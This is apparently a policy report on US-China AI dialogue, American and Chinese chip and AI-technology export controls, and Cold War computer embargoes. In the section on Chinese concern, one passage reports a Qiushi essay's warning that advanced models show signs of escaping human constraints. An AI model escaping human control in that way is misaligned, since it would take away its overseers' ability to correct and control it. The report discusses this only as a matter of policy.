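Before the next summit, Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also planned to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel with He Lifeng in Shenzhen. But the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results and that American officials said export controls were not negotiable.

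On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet chips didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in the Chinese summary of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The presidents may have discussed chips privately, but neither government announced anything about them.

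China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations in its summary, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. American officials made the more specific claims after they returned home.

**Military decisions.** On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said, more narrowly, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The second version covers much less, since an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains either version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither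 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The commitment covers more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker.

**Joint guardrails.** The same day, Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two remarks are compatible if he does not consider a deal between two presidents globalist. The guardrails remark is still the clearest sign in the record that Trump would consider a joint limit.

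**Competition and chips.** Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. He thought American companies needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that he was confident the "proper chip restrictions" were in place and remote access had been curtailed. He added that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

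Trump was less keen to sell China chips. He said he wanted China to get only older ones and could accept it getting none, although he warned that China would then make its own. Both men were discussing what the United States should withhold from China, and neither suggested that it limit its own chips in return for a Chinese limit.

### After Shenzhen

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, a date both sides had confirmed, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It was the only deadline both governments had put in writing. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. China's commerce ministry issued a long complaint about American policy on 1 December, and Qiu Wenxing, a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington, gave a speech on relations between the countries on 3 December. Press accounts of the complaint and the speech do not mention a new round of AI talks.

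Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of talks on AI safety had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Chinese officials could see a fight within the American government and did not know whom to talk to. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for moving slowly on chip controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued for a lighter approach.

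Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The wider summit is unlikely to produce rules on AI, because Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that American organisers had cut back the agenda by July, which made the event largely a backdrop for the two presidents.

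Beijing has tried to keep relations calm. On 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States, despite its anger over the chip rule. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Chinese officials were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* reported that Qiu said he hoped 2027 would be a "year of implementation".

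The two governments have little time before political conditions change. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and a new Congress controlled by the Democrats takes office the same month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship after that. The results so far also depend heavily on Trump and Xi getting on well, which is a weak basis for a treaty that has to outlast them. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

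### Does Chinese concern about AI mean consent to chip limits?

Some Chinese officials and party writers appear to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

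The essay matters because the theoretical case for a joint limit depends on fear, especially in the country that is behind. But a journal essay is not a negotiating position, and Xi's own public remarks are milder. "Human control" could mean testing models, supervising companies or keeping a soldier in the chain of command, none of which requires a country to own fewer chips.

Chinese officials also portray America's lightly regulated companies as the threat, and say China wants specialised AI for industry and public services rather than an all-powerful system, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who believes this could be very worried about superintelligence and still see no reason to restrict Chinese data centres.

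When Chinese officials talk about chip limits, they mean American export controls, which they regard as an attempt to hold China back. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. The commerce ministry was harsher on 1 December, accusing Washington of using its rules on remote computing and advanced semiconductors to suppress Chinese AI (蕭通, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects Chinese officials to raise the controls in any talks because the controls are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

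These objections concern limits that apply only to China. A cap on both countries would at least address the complaint of unfairness, and it might appeal to Beijing if it slowed the American companies that Chinese officials say they fear. But it could also lock in the American lead. Equal limits would avoid that problem only if the United States gave up or shut down far more computing power than China, which no American official has offered to do. We therefore cannot tell from the summits how Beijing would respond to such a proposal. So far, both governments have preferred to talk about AI risk without discussing a mutual limit on hardware.

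### What the talks should cover

MacCarthy and Schonander want a narrow dialogue. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Senior officials would also attend, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva. The two sides would not trade concessions, and the talks would exclude chip export controls, limits on freely downloadable models and Chinese access to American models. Sheehan calls this approach "parallel" because each country acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned.

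The approach needs almost no trust, because a government that shares a testing method and gets nothing useful back has lost little. It also fits what the two sides have managed to do so far. But it includes no conditional promises, so it cannot resolve a prisoner's dilemma. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that limits on release might come later, after the two sides have built some confidence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also starts with declarations and exchanges of information, so supporters of a chip cap could accept the same first steps.

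Others want the dialogue to go further sooner. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous military escalation. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would bind companies without reducing the number of chips in either country.

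Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would accept modest limits on American AI in return for limits on China's. He also wants tighter export controls to preserve as much of the American lead as possible, and argues that they would not prevent cooperation on safety. Xi's warm welcome for Trump in November, two days after the new chip rule, gives this argument some support. But agreeing to restrain its AI companies while Washington was openly trying to keep them behind would be a much larger risk for Beijing than holding a summit.

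An essay in China Focus, a publication at the University of California San Diego, argues for setting rules early, while few actors need to agree. Two governments can agree more easily than twenty, and only a handful of companies design and make most advanced AI chips. This is a reason not to spend years on confidence-building, especially if better algorithms keep reducing the hardware that a dangerous model needs. But it offers no way to persuade governments that are not yet willing to negotiate.

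Sceptics doubt that any deal could be verified. The promise about military decisions is a good example, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war unless the limits were clearly defined. Even with clear limits, each government would have to let its rival inspect its command system to verify compliance, which neither is likely to do.

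Chips are easier to check because inspectors can count them. But an honest count would be awkward for Beijing, since some of the advanced chips in China were supplied in violation of American law, and declaring them could expose their suppliers. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, doubts that China would want a discussion that "jeopardizes any supply networks it has built over the years". A treaty could offer an amnesty for chips already in the country, but Washington would then be forgiving the trade its prosecutors are trying to stop.

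## What each government has restricted on its own

While the two presidents talked about AI risk, each government kept tightening its own rules. The United States limits which AI chips Chinese companies may buy and, since November 2026, how much American computing power they may rent in other countries. China discourages its companies from buying the American chips that Washington does allow, uses its hold over critical minerals to push back, and has drafted export controls on its own AI technology. The record so far fits the prediction of fragmentation much better than that of joint control, although a joint limit could reuse some of these controls.

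### American chip controls since 2022

The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence for chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links in its best models and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the originals. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance density, roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. BIS also began to require licences for exports to dozens of other countries and to Chinese companies' branches anywhere in the world.

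Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's, but it moves data in and out of memory faster, which makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

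| Date | American decision | Main Nvidia data-centre chip open to Chinese buyers | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast chips with fast links | H800 | 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Link-speed test dropped, density test added | H20 | 2,400 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | None in the H20's class | – |
| July and August 2025 | H20 allowed again, for 15% of revenue | H20 | 2,400 |
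| December 2025 | H200 allowed, for 25% | H200 | 15,800 |

In eight months Washington went from blocking the H20 to approving a chip with more than six times its computing power.

BIS set out the conditions in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the main threshold of 2023, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A manufacturer may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and must show that no American order will be delayed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

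Sending the chips to an American laboratory may also allow the US to collect an import duty on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so sellers have to import them to send them to the laboratory. A US customs notice from the Cargo Systems Messaging Service sets a 25% duty on chips in two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, which include the H200 and MI325X. ABC News reported that Trump called the payment a tariff.

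Under the January rule, a Chinese company's chances of getting a licence also depended on where it would use the chips. It could apply to bring H200s into China, but BIS would still refuse by default if the company wanted them for its own data centre in Malaysia.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia instead of owning them, and the 2023 rule did not clearly forbid this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of America's best AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented foreign data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reported.

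The new BIS rule closes much of this route. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in certain countries. These are China, Macau and about two dozen places under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. Foreign subsidiaries also count if their ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

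The threshold equals about 760 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s, would exceed it. Running at half their peak speed, 760 H100s would need two months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 and about 21 years to match that used for Grok 4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for ordinary business and modest training runs, but not enough to compete at the frontier. The threshold is nearly 50 times the 16 H100 equivalents that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

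Splitting a large order between buildings does not avoid the restrictions if the buildings work together. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. Small rentals at unconnected sites still seem possible. They would be useful for running models, but much less so for training a large one, which needs chips that communicate constantly.

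Sellers must also get evidence of how the data centre screens its clients, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the operator won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

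The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre in Thailand begins to rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Operators that already rent out that much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

The rule has two notable gaps. First, computing used only for recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for each user, is exempt if the supplier reports it to BIS. However, Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts this exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days. Second, National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented inside the United States, because a chip in Texas, for example, has not been exported. Chinese companies are already looking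 for access to American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

The rule also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American-owned recipients are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports that list the product, its TPP, the quantity and everyone involved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, except in transactions between approved entities. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made in foreign factories. It also affects Israeli designers, who cannot use one of the two routes to approval.

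Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled exports of model weights, the parameters of a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took a year and a half to replace it. BIS still claims control over foreign-made AI chips that depend on American technology.

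Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new limits would probably delay the training of the company's next models, and Alibaba warned that they could affect its foreign data centres. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9% the day after the announcement as investors bet on domestic replacements, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

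### Did BIS have the authority?

Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A company in Malaysia that rents out computing time sends its customer none of these, and BIS used to advise that such a service was outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this support as an apparent admission that BIS needed new legislation, and expresses doubt that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

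The defence is that BIS regulates the hardware, not the service. Exporters have long needed licences for goods that will be used for certain purposes, and renting to Chinese companies is now one of them. This argument works well for new shipments but less well for installed chips, because BIS has to describe a change of customer as a "transfer" even though the machine has not moved or changed owner. WilmerHale adds that BIS never identified which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

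BIS also declared that much of the old rental business had been illegal since 2023. That year's rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says the rule always covered cases where a Chinese company was the buyer behind the transaction or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has asked companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals contestable.

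A court could accept the licence requirement for new exports and still reject the claims about the past. An act of Congress would settle most of the argument. The administration was divided over the rule, and BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

### What China discourages its companies from buying

Beijing's limits on purchases are harder to document because officials often give companies instructions without publishing a rule. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over supposed security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the H20 contained a back door. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid it.

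China took a firmer measure on 5 November 2025, issuing guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists this guidance among China's steps towards self-sufficiency, along with a requirement that chipmakers buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

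The best evidence about the H200 comes from Nvidia, which told American regulators in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products that Washington had licensed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). A less certain account comes from a newsletter writer, Jordamøn (*Two Can Play at That Game*, 2026), who says that Chinese customs officers received orders in January to block the chip. Jordamøn says Beijing wanted companies to buy Nvidia's products only for their operations abroad, while American licences required the chips to stay in China. The January rule confirms the American requirement. If Jordamøn is also right about Beijing's, no purchase of an H200 could have satisfied both governments.

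In November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. It made the announcement in the 11 days between its chief executive's resignation and his reinstatement.

### Minerals and retaliation

China's strongest leverage in this dispute is its control of raw materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in some chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip controls. In October 2025 it widened its controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, and scrutinized buyers in the semiconductor industry more closely. It also claimed authority over foreign producers that use Chinese materials, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology.

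China's pressure helped push Washington to back down in the trade war, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and China suspended the gallium ban and the newest rare-earth controls. The Business Times describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would add no new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals.

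The November rule broke that bargain as Beijing understood it. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule. There is no sign that any have followed. The extended pause on the gallium ban runs until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026), and a Chinese airline has since ordered 50 Boeing jets.

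China has responded faster before. On 5 August 2026 it answered an earlier set of American restrictions with several measures in a single day, including tighter controls on drone parts and a security investigation into imported printers, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). It probably held back in November more because Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen than because it accepted the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient but still had many options.

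Two decrees of April 2026 let Chinese officials order companies not to comply with foreign rules that China considers improper, and freeze the assets of those that disobey. Officials can also punish foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese ones. Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) points out that China has left key terms undefined and prohibits some supply-chain investigations on its territory. A data centre in Singapore could therefore break American rules by serving a Chinese customer and risk Chinese penalties by refusing. Even asking who owns the customer could cause trouble in China. Many companies could avoid the conflict only by choosing one country's chips and customers, which would lead to separate supply chains.

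### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, the government or critical infrastructure. Companies would need permission to export the designs for some advanced AI chips.

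So would the weights and private source code of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model had passed the first test, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four models had passed the second test. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also mentions a condition that the model was trained on "important data", a term Chinese regulators define very broadly.

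The draft's exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Companies would get automatic permission for open-source projects and for data centres they run abroad. ChinaTalk argues that several of the controls mainly protect intellectual property. For example, the draft would require a licence for a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed that purchase after a security review.

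The commerce ministry also gave a reason similar to the American one. It warned that "non-state actors" could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical systems, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But the draft makes open releases easier than private sales, and an openly released model would be available to criminals anywhere, so it is hard to see how the draft would keep dangerous models from terrorists.

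The public could comment on the draft list until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the 40 technologies in advance, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The list covers designs and know-how rather than finished processors, so it would not stop Huawei from selling chips abroad.

### How the two systems compare

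| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keep a lead in AI and deny computing power to foreign militaries | Reduce dependence on American suppliers, protect Chinese technology and gain leverage |
| Object controlled | AI chips, servers, large-scale rental and chipmaking equipment | Purchases of American chips, critical minerals and, in draft, AI models and chip designs |
| Reach abroad | Data centres in any foreign country that use controlled chips | Foreign goods with Chinese rare earths (suspended) and transfers by Chinese companies (draft) |
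| Enforcement | Published rules, licences and prosecutions | Licences, registration, customs checks and private instructions to companies |
| Limit on the country's own AI | None | None |

The last row shows how both systems differ from joint control. An American company may gather a million H100s in one place and train whatever it likes on them, and a Chinese company may do the same with Huawei's chips if Huawei can make that many. China presses its own buyers about where their chips come from, not how much computing power they end up with. Washington's January rule even protects American companies' access to chips by putting their orders ahead of China's.

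The two governments sometimes measure AI in the same way. China's proposed control on model weights uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, as the control in the US AI Diffusion Rule, and China's commerce ministry said it had looked at international practice. But the United States repealed its control a month after China proposed this one. Neither country ever used the threshold to limit what its companies could train at home.

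Parts of the November rule would be useful for enforcing a joint limit. Inspectors would need a common unit such as aggregate TPP, a definition of linked sites so that nobody could split up a cluster to evade the limit, and records of who uses each data centre. BIS now has all three, at least on paper. Under a treaty, though, American officials would have to share such records with Beijing and apply the same checks to data centres in Virginia and Texas.

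### Trading controls for money or concessions

Critics worry that Washington has damaged its credibility by selling exceptions to rules it justified on national security grounds. A 25% payment doesn't make an H200 less useful to the Chinese army. The sale was reckless if the danger was real, and otherwise the control was a trade barrier, as Beijing has always maintained. The theoretical case for a joint limit requires each government to believe that the other fears a catastrophe enough to keep its word, and a government that accepts a share of the revenue gives its rival reason to doubt that fear.

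The repeated reversals also make American promises look short-lived. Jordamøn argues that each change taught Chinese planners not to rely on American chips. A country that agreed to limit its own computing power in return for access to American chips would be relying on such a promise.

Supporters reply that the sales give the United States power over China. Huang argues that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to that of a drug dealer who hooks customers to gain power over them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that it can work, because China is determined to build its own chips and would only use American ones to catch up in the meantime. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports Amodei, since China can't become dependent on chips it doesn't buy. But Tencent's trouble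 after the November rule shows that Chinese companies still depended heavily on rented chips.

The truce is the better argument for bargaining. Each government gave up something the other wanted, each could retaliate, and the arrangement has lasted more than a year despite complaints from both sides. That makes it more like a binding agreement than anything the summits have produced on AI. It has also been fairly easy to monitor. American officials noticed when shipments of magnets fell short, because factories were waiting for them, and Beijing could read the November rule on the day it came out. A limit on computing power would need inspectors, which the truce does not, because nobody would be waiting for the chips in a secret data centre.

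Washington has traded access to chips for magnets and a share of the revenue but, as far as anyone has disclosed, never for a Chinese limit on AI. Officials kept chips out of the AI dialogue while bargaining over them in trade talks. When chips are sold for cash, China has no further obligation once it has paid. If Washington offered chips in exchange for inspections or a cap, China would have something to lose by cheating, and the same controls could then support a security agreement.

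After the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips, members of Congress are pushing bills to take decisions about chip exports away from the president. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licences for countries such as China. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a commentary in The Business Times, says that together the bills would write export controls into law, so that no president could trade them away. If they passed, Beijing would have less reason to think it could get the controls lifted through a deal, but a president who wanted to offer China chips in return for a joint limit would first have to persuade Congress.

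## What earlier limits on computers and other goods did

Buyers have found ways around nearly every restriction governments have placed on computers, but some restrictions still achieved their purpose. Five cases help explain why some limits work and others fail: a Western embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc, a Brazilian ban on foreign machines, a Chinese ban on bitcoin mining, a graphics card designed to limit one kind of work, and a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

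### How CoCom set its limits

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. No treaty created it, and it could not punish anyone. Officials met in Paris, every decision had to be unanimous, and each government then applied the decisions under its own law, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress.

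The members argued mostly about civilian goods with military uses, above all computers, and rarely about weapons or nuclear materials. A company that wanted to sell a forbidden item could ask for an exception, which every member had to approve. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and refused only 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Although the United States wanted the strictest embargo, its companies were the biggest source of exceptions. They usually made close to half of the requests, because they led the world in computers.

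At first Washington could pressure allies that needed its money. In 1949 Western Europe received about $6.3 billion in American aid and did only $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed in CoCom but competed for communist customers. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how, in 1968, American delegates opposed selling China any listed computer, while Japan and Britain wanted to sell. In 1972 a Japanese company suggested that the prime minister take computers to Beijing as souvenirs, but CoCom's rules were an obstacle. By March 1975 members had dropped special restrictions for China on every item except computers, 41 of the 42.

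CoCom rated computers by their processing data rate, in millions of bits a second. In 1974 the United States decided to raise the limit for routine sales from 8 to 32. The decision, reproduced in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), required the seller to visit the computer every month, or every quarter for slower models, and check that the customer was still using it for the approved purpose. In 1976 the White House approved a sale to China that did not meet these safeguards, partly because the sale served American foreign policy.

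CoCom's members agreed in 1984 to raise the ceiling by half, to 48, as *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* reported. American officials soon disagreed about what the number meant. According to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, the Defense Department called it a red line that effectively banned faster mainframes. Commerce officials replied that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line and that faster machines only received closer scrutiny. A treaty on AI chips would have to specify how to treat chips above its threshold, as well as the threshold itself.

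### How embargoed computers reached the Soviet Union

Most of the diverted goods left the United States legally. Nearly 80% of the enforcement cases in a draft review in the CIA file involved illegal activity in Western Europe. Usually someone there had received the goods under a valid American licence and sent them on. American investigators depended on allied governments that were slower, less strict and often unwilling to let them investigate locally. More than half of the cases began with information from other traders. French and German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched their competitors for commercial reasons, which helped enforce the embargo.

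*Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991), a review by American scientists and engineers with access to secret intelligence, found that buyers outside CoCom often resold what they had lawfully imported. Their governments enforced controls weakly and imposed small penalties, and some did not regard the Soviet Union as a threat. By 1990, most Soviet acquisitions came through such resales or legal purchases outside CoCom, and spying had become less important for goods that also had civilian uses. The embargo did not apply to personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, so Soviet buyers could get those too.

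In the best-known illegal sale, in the early 1980s, a Japanese company supplied Soviet factories with precision milling machines and a Norwegian company supplied the computerised controls. The factories used them to make quieter propellers, which made submarines harder to find. A handful of machines did lasting damage, although the embargo was keeping out many others.

Evading export controls was expensive for the Soviet Union in ways that a smuggler's price would not show. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, using Soviet archives, that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all try to buy the same IBM computer. They often outbid one another, and industrial ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines.

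### Did the embargo work?

Soviet industry copied IBM and DEC computers but could not make chips good enough for later models. In *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper from just after the Cold War, Goodman, Levin and colleagues put the Soviet limit for reliable mass production at about 30,000 transistors per chip, when Western manufacturers were fitting well over a million. The National Academies reported that the United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986, and that the Soviet Union was at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key areas.

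Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked. The gap in computing shows that smuggling did not let the Soviet Union catch up. It is weaker evidence that the embargo caused the gap, because Soviet computing also suffered from a cumbersome economy, which Goodman and colleagues blame along with poor chips.

CoCom had much less success with ordinary computers. A National Academy of Sciences study of 1988 called the attempt to restrict a broad range of computer products unsuccessful, because many manufacturers in many countries now sold them, as Markoff (1988), in *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, reported. Three years later the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) tried to separate the machines worth controlling from the rest. Supercomputers were large and rare, and needed the maker's help for years. Inspectors could find them, and operators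 could log who used them. Commodities were beyond control. A computer counted as one if it met six of eight criteria, among them:

- Manufacturers had made at least a million.
- It cost less than $25,000.
- At least two countries outside CoCom produced it.
- It took up less than a cubic metre.

A modern CPU is a commodity by this standard. AI accelerators are harder to classify. Very few companies can make them, as with supercomputers, but the chips are small and manufacturers sell them by the million. Goodman and colleagues noted that tens or hundreds of microprocessors could fit in a suitcase. An accelerator on its board is bulkier, but still much easier to move than a Cray supercomputer was.

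### How the thresholds went out of date

In 1991 American agencies still classed any computer that could do 100 million decimal operations a second as a supercomputer. The National Academies' subpanel cited a forecast that desktop machines would pass that speed the same year. Officials would then have had to police tens of thousands of sites instead of a few hundred. CoCom had lifted controls on many ordinary computers in June 1990, and its next revision halved the list of controlled civilian technologies and decontrolled many minicomputers and workstations, according to Tech Monitor.

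The problem outlived CoCom, which broke up in 1994 when its members could no longer agree on whom to restrict. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give the later American limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second:

| Year | Limit or typical speed | MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Licence needed above | 195 |
| 1994 | Licence needed above | 1,500 |
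| 1996 | Licence needed for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia above | 7,000 |
| 2004 | Most new desktop computers | 6,000–12,000 |

The limit for those civilian buyers rose 36-fold in four years. Even so, within another eight years shops were selling desktop computers that ran as fast as the machines the limit had covered.

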